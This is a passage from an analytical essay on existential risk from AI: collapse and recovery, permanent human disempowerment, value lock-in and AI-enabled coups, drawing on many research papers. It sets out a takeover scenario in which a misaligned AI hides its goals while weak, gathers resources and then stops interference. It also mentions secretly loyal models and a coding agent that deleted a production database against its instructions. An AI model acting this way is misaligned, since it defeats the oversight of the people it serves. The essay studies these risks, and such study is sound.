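Hostile AI systems that survived the collapse would undermine several of the arguments for recovery. Scattered groups are safe from a regional drought, but a system that could reach all of them would be a shared threat, which makes the $q^n$ calculation too optimistic. The grace period might never begin if machines controlled the warehouses or the farmland. A long wait would also be far more dangerous. For illustration, suppose surviving systems have a 0.1% chance each year of ending the recovery effort for good. The chance of lasting 100 years is then 90%, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years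 is 37%, compared with 99.9% under the lowest natural extinction rate. The danger depends on how long hostile systems could run without the power stations and chip factories of the civilization they had destroyed. Systems that needed human industry would fail soon after it did, but systems that could maintain themselves might outlast any attempt to wait for them to fail.

Knowledge of how to build dangerous AI could itself be a lasting obstacle to recovery, like the one in Bostrom's example of a destructive discovery that nobody can erase. It would probably cause trouble late in the recovery, because people living in villages can't manufacture advanced chips. Civilization might then recover most of the way and collapse again when it regained the ability to run such systems, which would be a case of recurrent collapse.

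Civilization could collapse without a hostile AI if people depend on machines they can't repair. The economists Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that stops working. Manheim argues in a paper on systemic existential risk that a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile and that technological progress might make such fragility inevitable. Rodriguez describes an experiment that illustrates how this fragility can arise. Participants ran imaginary power companies that each supplied ten cities, and some companies could move spare power between cities. Sharing power saves money in normal times, but the companies that shared were 35 times more likely to fail in all ten cities at once.

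AI could worsen this problem by taking over skilled work, because people who no longer practise a trade have little tacit knowledge of it to pass on. Manuals would help less if AI had produced the designs and no person had ever fully understood them. Abandoned machinery could also be dangerous. The world has about 440 civilian nuclear reactors, and some rely on backup generators to keep cooling water moving after a power failure. Rodriguez thinks some could melt down if nobody tended them, although not enough to make the whole earth uninhabitable. Dependence on AI would be worst in rich countries, whereas a subsistence farmer who had never relied on it would lose much less when it failed.

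Surviving technology might also speed up recovery. An AI failure, unlike a nuclear war, could leave roads, libraries and factories undamaged. Solar panels would keep producing some electricity, and a computer with a working language model could answer a novice's questions about smelting or surgery, which a book can't do. These would help only temporarily unless people used them to rebuild the industries that make replacement parts. Even simple leftovers could save a lot of time. Rodriguez gives the example of the precision screw. The first accurate one took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to make, but a survivor who finds one in a scrapyard can use it to cut many more.

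An AI system might also allow people to farm and raise families but destroy any power station they built. The survivors would then fail to recover because the system is stronger than they are and stops them, which answers Bostrom's demand for an explanation. They would remain unable to recover for as long as they could not remove the system or change its goals.

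## Permanent loss of human control

Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost meaningful influence over the course of civilization and have no realistic way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki use separate quantities for how much influence people have at a given time and the chance that they will keep or regain it. These can differ widely, because people with almost no influence today might recover it within a generation, and people who still run everything might already be on course to lose their influence for good.

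To have influence, people must be able, through their institutions, to set the aims of important systems, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, but they don't have to supervise every machine or understand how it works. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people could stay in control of what they care about, such as their food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems that help provide it. They could also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted the systems they depend on. An AI that first shaped people's wishes and then granted them all would leave people without control, because they would no longer be setting the goals.

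The economist Tyler Cowen has asked when humans were ever in control. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that no single body was ever in charge, but human preferences, weighted very unequally, have shaped most outcomes, and rulers have always needed people's cooperation. Disempowerment means losing this scattered influence, which can happen even if humanity never had a common plan.

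### Testing the definition

Delegation to AI counts as disempowerment only if people cannot revoke it. Suppose a city lets an AI run its power grid but keeps engineers who could take over, a contract it can cancel and a council that voters can replace. The city still has influence over the grid. If the engineers retire and no other supplier exists, the city keeps its legal right to cancel but cannot run the grid without the AI, so it has lost real influence. Humanity as a whole would be disempowered only if the same thing had happened to most important decisions everywhere.

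A temporary loss of control does not qualify either. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that deleted an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing, but people easily regained control. Even a worldwide loss of control would not qualify if people later recovered their influence, just as Bostrom's ten-year empire would not be an existential catastrophe.

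A rich population that permanently has no say meets the definition, but its situation is less clearly an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that whether it is one depends partly on which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Mowshowitz accepts that a future outside human control could be good, but thinks such a good outcome would be very hard to arrange, especially if people had lost control by accident.

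### Sudden takeover

The traditional account of AI takeover relies on two ideas, described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many goals require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In an example attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI tasked with proving a mathematical conjecture endangers people, without any malice toward them, by taking over the earth's resources to build supercomputers.

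A takeover might begin when developers build an AI that can plan and act over long periods but whose goals differ from the ones they intended. The AI would behave well while it was weak, because people would correct it or shut it down if they noticed the difference. Meanwhile it would gain access to money, computers or weapons, perhaps because people found it useful and gave it more authority. Once it was strong enough to win, it would act to stop anyone from interfering.

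Each step of the argument could fail. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it does not imply that every capable AI will seek power. A system that excels at mathematics may have little effect on the world unless it has the freedom to act, access to useful tools and enough time to carry out a plan.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence without a takeover or any sudden advance in AI. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they need human work and thought to function, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without that need.

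People earn money by working and spend it on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of it for over a century. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. AI workers can also be copied, and employers do not owe them a minimum wage. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which speeds up the change. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe. Once people have less to spend, firms have less reason to make what people want.

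States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to educate their citizens and share power with them. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and had automated armed forces would need its citizens even less. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, but automated forces might never do so. AI surveillance might also let the state stop a revolt, the citizens' last resort, before it began.

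Cultures have depended on people to pass them on. An ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, but AIs could spread such an ideology without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Sydney became famous online and so entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

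The links between these systems can do damage, even though each system might be expected to correct the others. A government could tax AI profits and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Those people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

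All of this could happen without any AI disobeying its instructions, rebelling or conspiring with other AIs. Although the process is called "gradual", it may not be slow. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of five to ten years for the whole process and thinks people could pass the point of no return even sooner.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh calls a risk "decisive" if it involves an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. A risk is "accumulative" if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. In her example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and surveillance is almost universal. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs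 that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock makes it collapse.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) groups Kasirzadeh's scenario with gradual disempowerment as a slow loss of control. That scenario ends in unrecovered collapse, but gradual disempowerment needs no triggering shock and could end with the economy booming. The speed of a catastrophe therefore does not determine its outcome. A sudden takeover could also leave people alive and comfortable, if the AI had some reason to look after them.

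### Whether people could regain control

After a sudden takeover, the AI would have a lasting reason to keep people powerless, since they might shut it down if they regained control. Gradual disempowerment may not involve an AI with this motive, so the argument that it would be permanent has to rest on people's lack of leverage. In the past, people could strike, desert or revolt, and a regime that failed to meet their basic needs eventually collapsed because it depended on them. These threats lose their force if machines do the work and the policing. Competition would also make control harder to regain, because a country that took decisions back from AI could fall behind countries that didn't. People would therefore have to cooperate across the world after losing most of their means of doing so.

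People could also lose the skills they would need to regain control. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions that bypass human judgement gradually lose the experts who could challenge an AI's decisions, and never find it worthwhile to replace them. In the paper's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These numbers illustrate the model's assumptions and are not a forecast, because no such society has ever existed to measure.

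These arguments give good reasons to think that recovery would be hard, but weaker reasons to think it would remain impossible forever. If every AI still obeyed its owner, a worldwide agreement among the owners could in principle reverse the loss of control. A permanent loss is more plausible if the AIs no longer obey anyone, or if they have shaped people's wishes so thoroughly that nobody wants to reverse it.

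Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that societies would notice what was happening and resist. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička thinks that expecting very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

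This is a strong objection to the idea that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues also think people can still prevent it. Their proposals include taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AIs may own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have a reason to evade any rule that reduces their profits, and countries that reject the rule may become more powerful. Resistance also has to succeed while people still have leverage. Jedlička himself lists lock-in among the social processes these scenarios neglect, and lock-in could preserve a bad outcome as easily as a good one.

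Another possible safeguard, which Kulveit and colleagues include among their proposals, is to give each person an AI that faithfully represents their interests. Mowshowitz considers a world in which everyone has an obedient superhuman AI and concludes that people would still lose control. An AI that has to wait for its owner's approval is slower than one that can pursue a goal without it, so owners who let their AIs act alone outcompete those who don't. People then no longer make the decisions, even though every AI has done what its owner asked. The argument's strength depends on how much supervision disadvantages a firm. If it reduced profits by 1%, a modest subsidy could make up the difference. If it made the firm a hundred times slower, almost no subsidy would be large enough.

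Property rights might protect people even if they had no useful work. Cowen expects humans to own the AIs, with ownership spread widely enough to provide checks and balances. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will choose to make their AIs autonomous. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. They also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider the possibility that humans would become too weak to defend their property.

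The English example suggests only that owners can lose influence when an economy changes quickly, not that anyone will seize their property. Secure property could keep people rich, but it would preserve their influence only if they owned a large share of the economy and still decided how to use it.

### How disempowered people might live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. As an invented example, suppose economic output grows a hundredfold while people's share of it falls from 100% to 2%. Their total income doubles, but 98% of the economy now serves other purposes. People could still become poorer in practice if AIs bid up the prices of food, land and energy.

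If humans permanently lost control but still lived comfortably, crime might be low and public services excellent, and elections might continue without affecting important decisions. Human culture could even flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever of making and sharing their art but are relatively marginal in the states where they live.

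Destitute people would have lost much more than their influence. AIs might outbid them for scarce resources, and suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure people need to survive. Entertainment could stay cheap even as necessities became unaffordable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI risks, ends its account of gradual loss of control with people who have lost their jobs and cannot afford what they need to live.

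People might also live in a condition worse than death. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that treats people as threats to manage, and they compare powerless humans to cattle on an industrial farm, though they do not use that category. A cruel ideology that AIs kept going could do more harm than any past one, because the ruin of its followers would not end it. Lasting torment is more likely to result from a hostile regime, or from a system that has some use for people, than from neglect, because something has to keep the victims alive. Destitution tends to end when its victims recover or die.

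How people lose power does not determine which condition they end up in. Chin and colleagues summarize work by Bales that distinguishes domination, in which AIs actively exercise power over people, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer obtain desirable things, and disenfranchisement, in which AIs play the main part in determining humanity's future. People might be comfortable when disenfranchised but destitute when incapacitated. Domination could lead to any of the three conditions, because the ruling AIs may be kind, neglectful or cruel.

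Economists cannot distinguish these conditions by mortality figures. If eight billion people lost all influence, the death toll could be zero whether they lived in comfort or in torment. A regime that stopped its victims from dying would have the lowest mortality of all. Destitution might cause many early deaths, but so might a famine from which society fully recovered. To compare the conditions, economists would have to value each one separately.

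### Whether extinction would follow

Disempowerment could be a lasting condition or a stage on the way to extinction. Mowshowitz expects extinction to follow fairly soon, but he distinguishes the point at which humanity has no way out from the point at which people die. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away but extinction 10 to 20 years away, partly because robotics is difficult.

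The main reason to expect extinction is competition for resources. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that an indifferent AI would consume the living world for its energy. Recalling an old calculation, he estimates that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy a square metre receives from sunlight in a day. Even a small head start from this energy could help an AI reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe made them unreachable. Kulveit and colleagues quote a less exotic forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede the earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion or war.

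Some people reply that a powerful AI could spare humanity by giving up almost none of its resources. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI that has surrounded the sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by about 0.000000045%. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, the same fraction of his $170 billion, which Arnault would not give a stranger just because the fraction was so small. The analogy counters the idea that people would be spared only because sparing them takes so little. It has little bearing on an AI that cared about them slightly, since people do spend small sums on things they care about only a little.

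In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that industrial expansion by all-powerful AIs would cause extinction unless they had some motive to keep humans alive. A very small motive might be enough, but the survivors might not live well. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. It might instead scan their brains and keep only digital copies, which would take fewer resources than keeping their bodies alive but would be human extinction by the strict definition. A very small motive would also be unlikely to save many people from an AI that actively wanted to kill them.

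In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects an AI takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back. He argues that industry could kill people as a side effect only if the AI had disempowered everyone almost instantly and cared about them just enough not to kill them deliberately. This argument is weaker for gradual disempowerment, in which people might lose the means to fight long before anyone's life was in danger.

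Whether people survive disempowerment also depends on how many AIs hold power. A single ruling AI could set aside a tiny share of its resources for people without putting itself at a disadvantage to a rival. Mowshowitz argues that competing AIs would offer less protection, because none of them would be in charge either. Any AI that reserved land or energy for humans might lose out to one that didn't. On the other hand, the AIs in a gradual scenario would begin as products designed to serve people, so they might be more likely to care about human survival than an AI that had seized power. Disempowerment therefore makes extinction more likely but not certain.

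### Bounded and permanent loss of control

Official definitions do not require a loss of control to be permanent. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Even that loss could be temporary, because people may later find a path that was not clear at first.

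In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and persistence:

- "Deviation" covers minor harm that is easy to stop, such as the deleted database.
- "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost.
- "Strict loss of control" covers harm that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

Deviation becomes bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, based on a US government threshold for national-level events. Bounded loss becomes strict loss at existential catastrophe. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough for them to estimate the damage. Eight were bounded losses and four were strict losses, all involving human extinction.

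Permanent disempowerment is missing because Stix and colleagues considered it too uncertain for their method. The method would also have trouble representing it. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly, while persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but the graph uses the same estimate of economic damage for both. Comfortable disempowerment might cause no economic damage and still be impossible to reverse, so it would need a low severity score and a high persistence score, which a single estimate cannot produce.

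Persistence, as Stix and colleagues measure it, also differs from permanence because it concerns whether a harm can be interrupted. They compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes, which does not include standing the fallen ones up again. If people stopped an AI attack but civilization never recovered, the attack would count as bounded under this measure but as strict under their description of strict loss, which rules out any later recovery.

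The definitions also disagree about a rich population with no say whose AIs all follow their instructions:

| Scheme | Must the loss be permanent? | Would this population have lost control? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | No, because people can still direct each model |
| International AI Safety Report | No, but there must be no clear path back | No, because each AI is still under someone's control |
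| *Loss of Control Playbook* | Only for strict loss | Outside its scope |
| Chin and colleagues | No, people can lose control by degrees | Yes, over humanity's largest goals |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Yes | Yes, if it has no realistic way to regain influence |

The two official definitions cover control over AI systems, but disempowerment is a loss of influence over the future. A regulator applying either one could test every model, find that each obeyed its instructions, and miss a gradual disempowerment already under way.

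## Value lock-in

Value lock-in means that one set of values or one regime has become so entrenched that later generations cannot revise it. It differs from loss of control, which is about who holds power. People can lose control to AIs whose goals are still changing, and a regime that nobody can ever remove might have a human at its head. The two questions combine into four kinds of world:

| Who holds power | Values can still change | Values are fixed |
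|---|---|---|
| People | An open society | A permanent human dictatorship |
| AI | Competing AIs whose goals drift | A single AI with fixed goals |

In an open society, voters can dismiss a government and children can reject their parents' beliefs. A permanent dictatorship is under human control only in the sense that a human gives the orders, since everyone else has lost their influence. If competing AIs take control from people, their goals shift as they adapt to one another, so nobody can tell what they will be pursuing in a thousand years. Under a single AI with fixed goals, people have lost control and the governing values can no longer change. The AI in Growiec and Prettner's work that cannot correct its goals belongs in the same category.

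Lock-in can happen without a tyrant. If voters today freely adopted a constitution for AI systems to enforce forever, their grandchildren could not amend it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that a dictator who rules forever could change his mind at any time but may never do so. If "cannot revise" meant that escape was impossible, the definition would exclude this case, which is one of the most important. MacAskill prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On that definition, global value lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might ever adopt becomes much smaller. Society can keep changing within the smaller range, and there is no sharp boundary because "much smaller" is a matter of degree. Riedel has also proposed a narrower definition, quoted in *What is lock-in*,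 in which a single AI decision-maker with stable values rules at the highest level. That covers only the bottom right cell of the table.

### How AI could make lock-in last

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, but they die, their heirs disagree with them, officials disobey and rivals invade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, would let people build institutions that pursue the same values for millions of years and perhaps trillions. To illustrate the argument, MacAskill imagines a dominant world power that wants to fix a constitution forever. The power trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution and puts it in charge of the robots that serve as police and soldiers.

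The values must first survive unchanged. A computer can copy a file exactly, and the ruling power can keep copies of the AGI in many places. If ten copies each had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year would be 1 in 100 billion billion. The ruling power could also restart the original AGI from time to time to check that its successors still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

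Exact copying also preserves mistakes. If training gave the AGI slightly wrong goals, every copy would have them. The original might have no settled view on a question nobody had thought of when it was built, and teaching it enough to answer might change its values. The copies aren't fully independent either, since a saboteur with access to the whole storage system could corrupt them all.

The institutions must also keep serving the same goals. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. No one in such a government would die of old age, and a conspiracy within it would require copies of Stalin to turn against each other. Citizens might not rebel either, because a regime that can design the preferences of new AIs, and perhaps of children, can create a population that sincerely supports it and needs no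 surveillance.

This step depends on AI alignment. A dictator who fails to align the AIs may lose power to them, which moves the world from the top row of the table to the bottom. AIs also change as they learn from their work, and comparing them with the original is useful only if someone can tell what goals a neural network has. Even if the AIs obey perfectly, the ruler could still change his mind. MacAskill suggests that people might prevent this by altering their own minds. A zealot, for example, might choose to make his faith unshakeable.

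Finally, lock-in requires that no outsider be strong enough to interfere. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Without a world government, lock-in is still possible if defence is much easier than attack, because each country could then keep its own regime indefinitely. Countries could also bind one another with treaties that AIs enforce. If settlers could easily defend other star systems, whoever claimed the most systems at the start might keep them permanently.

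The weak point is that defensive advantages have never lasted. Castles and trenches worked until someone invented a way to defeat them. MacAskill replies that invention may eventually run out, but a regime would have to survive until then. It might also face alien rivals, since he thinks there is roughly an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth died out.

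A regime doesn't have to solve all these problems at once. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Some invented numbers show how much it matters:

| Risk that the regime falls | Chance of lasting 1,270 years | Chance of lasting 1.3 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every decade | 1 in 650,000 | Practically zero |
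| 10% in each period, with periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on | 48% | 17% |
| The same, but the risk also halves each period | 81% | 81% |

In the second row, the regime almost certainly falls eventually, though it may take millions of years. In the third, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The case for permanent lock-in therefore depends on whether the dangers to a regime shrink quickly enough as it becomes more secure. History can't settle this, because past rulers never had the technology. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest.

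He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly from causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is his personal judgement, not the output of a model. If it is roughly right, an analysis that covered only extinction and AI takeover would miss more than half of that reduction.

### Human dictatorship with AI

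*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could seize power without needing help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who might refuse. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AIs loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which would remain when governments and armies adopted them. A few people could also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

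Sole access becomes less likely as capabilities spread, but the spread creates another danger. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that once other companies and open models have such abilities, disrupting important digital infrastructure will take fewer people. A small group could then exploit the disruption at an opportune moment. But disrupting a government is much easier than ruling a country, and a permanent dictatorship would also require the lasting institutions described above.

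A coup might not leave its leader in power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting one would probably make it very easy for misaligned AIs to seize power for themselves. If the AIs instead took over a country and handed it to the person who had instructed them, that would be some evidence that they were aligned.

MacAskill doubts that a dictator would give up power or spend centuries reflecting on how to use it, though either is possible in principle. His reason is that moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views, and a dictator need never hear an opposing argument. He also thinks people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. A world dictator might torture his enemies for entertainment, which could make the future worse than extinction.

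### When lock-in is a catastrophe

Some forms of lock-in might be welcome. Few people would object if it became impossible to repeal the ban on slavery, and two countries could both gain from an unbreakable treaty that prevented a war between them. A lock-in is an existential catastrophe only if it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

Ord calls the bad cases unrecoverable dystopias and divides them by how many of the inhabitants want them. An "enforced" dystopia is one that only some inhabitants want, and the EA Forum's entry on dystopia gives Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as an example. For an "undesired" dystopia, which nobody wants, the entry describes a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but it persists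 without a ruler because nobody can safely be the first to stop.

Most inhabitants of a "desired" dystopia approve of it. Ord's examples, which Convergence Analysis quotes, include a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion and one that never recognizes some serious injustice. He would even count a permanent end to technological progress, if humanity could have achieved far more. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time but may miss out on most of the life it could have had.

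Bostrom's category of "flawed realization" covers similar cases among technologically mature civilizations. Such a civilization realizes only a small part of the possible value, or starts well but degenerates, for example because it has split into factions that can never reunite. Bostrom therefore judges a civilization by its long-run prospects rather than by how good life is at first. He regards a delay of several million years as brief, because it would take billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources that might eventually be available.

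Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a delightful future may capture little of the possible value. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, on an Earth where nature has been restored. This society might still make a serious moral mistake, such as owning digital minds that deserve rights, or having blissful experiences but no friendships or knowledge, if those matter in themselves. It might also be too small. The part of the universe that humanity could affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, so if value increases in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

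In one simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. Because the factors are multiplied, a future that does well on all but one can still lose nearly all its value if the last is close to zero. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48, or about 15 times as much.

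*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out a serious limitation of the model. Because the model multiplies positive numbers, it cannot represent futures that are worse than nothing, and even a dictator's torture chambers would have a small positive value. The comparison with the best future can also make a future seem worse than it is. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against treating a future worth 0.001% of the best one as barren, since its people might have wonderful lives.

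How bad a lock-in is also depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that, in the five-factor model, a pleasant regime fixes the value of the future at 0.05. That is about a tenth of the best realistic future, so if "potential" means the best that could still happen, the regime has destroyed about 90% of it. But 0.05 is above the average of 0.03, so the lock-in would be an improvement by Greaves's expected-value test. The average might be much higher if people deliberately aimed for the best futures. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) illustrates this with aircraft. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The more likely people are to find and choose a very good future, the more value is lost in a pleasant lock-in.

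### The dispute over value

People who disagree about ethics will disagree about which lock-ins are catastrophes. According to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian could count it as a dystopia if everyone had the life of today's most privileged people forever, because a world optimized for happiness would be so much better. A future of machines without consciousness would be a catastrophe on many ethical theories, but perhaps not for someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering.

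Bostrom replies that some cases are uncontroversial. Almost everyone would condemn a future in which a few miserable people scrape a living from a ruined environment while powerful technology stands unused. For the disputed cases, he treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about danger. If people don't know whether an outcome would be terrible, and have no reason to think it would be good, they have some reason to avoid it. He imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, it might be dismally flawed without their knowing it. He therefore sees value in keeping options open and improving our judgement before making a permanent choice.

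This is a good argument against locking in a whole way of life, because it does not require knowing the correct theory of value, but it is weaker against locking in a few basic protections. A society that can revise everything can also abolish free speech or bring back slavery, and MacAskill notes that not locking in one's values can seem reckless if fascists might later take over.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to give weight to several theories at once. In their example, a person divides their confidence equally among three versions of utilitarianism. Under one version, there is no limit to how good a future can be, and the common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (1). Under the other two, there is a limit, and the utopia scores 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the person would be indifferent between the utopia and a gamble with a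 53% chance of the best future and a 47% chance of extinction.

That average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same under all three theories, a choice Moorhouse and MacAskill call arbitrary. They compare a cautious option, which offers a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one, which offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The ambitious option is far worse than extinction under one way of putting the theories on a common scale, and much better than the cautious option under another. Averaging therefore doesn't resolve the dispute about value, because the result depends on which scale is chosen.

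Leaving out lock-in would not avoid the dispute, however, because how bad an AI takeover would be in the long term depends on how valuable the AI successors would be. The long-term harm of extinction also depends partly on the value of possible successors, since MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop civilization.

### What population and consumption leave out

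Two worlds could each have ten billion people and the same rising consumption, though one is an open society and the other is ruled by a permanent dictator who designed his people to adore him. An economist who measured welfare by population and consumption would score both worlds equally, and would score the dictatorship higher if it prevented a destructive war.

Surveys of life satisfaction would not reveal the difference, because the dictator's subjects would sincerely say they were happy. Political statistics might not reveal it either. In the future Sahoo describes, people still vote and governments still pass budgets in 2050, but AI systems make the real decisions according to values fixed in 2026.

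Digital minds would make the figures even harder to interpret. If statisticians counted them as equipment, their work would raise human consumption but their suffering would not be recorded. Counting them as people could make the population rise sharply even if most of them had short and worthless lives.

Better data would not solve the whole problem, because much of the loss consists of things that never happen, such as a reform nobody can make or a way of life nobody can try. To tell the two worlds apart, an economist would have to value those missing possibilities.

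## How growth models turn every catastrophe into extinction

Economists who weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers mostly use the same basic formula for humanity's welfare. It starts from the utility, or wellbeing, that a typical person gets from consumption at each date, and gives less weight to later dates. It then multiplies utility by the survival term, which is one while humanity exists and zero afterwards, and adds up all future dates:

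$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption per person at time $t$, $u$ converts consumption into utility, $\rho$ is the discount rate and $S_t$ is the survival term. Some versions also multiply by the number of people. Since nobody knows when extinction might come, $S_t$ can instead be the probability that humanity still exists at time $t$.

The discount rate determines how much the distant future matters. At 3% a year, utility a century from now counts for about 5% of the same utility today. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, objects to applying such rates to human lives. He points out that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive now.

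Utility rises with consumption, but more slowly as people get richer. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, $\gamma$, sets how quickly the gains shrink. If $\gamma$ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If $\gamma$ is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before, so no number of doublings can add more than twice as much as the first. Utility has a ceiling whenever $\gamma$ is above 1, and economists then call it "bounded". People with a higher $\gamma$ are less willing to gamble, because winning would add little to their utility and losing could take away a lot.

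The modeller also has to choose a utility for death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets it at zero and notes that any other number would work if the rest of the scale moved with it. The results depend on how far above death he places life today. US estimates suggest that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. With $\gamma$ at 2, this puts life today at 6 on a scale where death is 0 and infinite wealth is 7. Infinite wealth would therefore add only a sixth as much utility as extinction would take away.

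### Jones's risk cutoff

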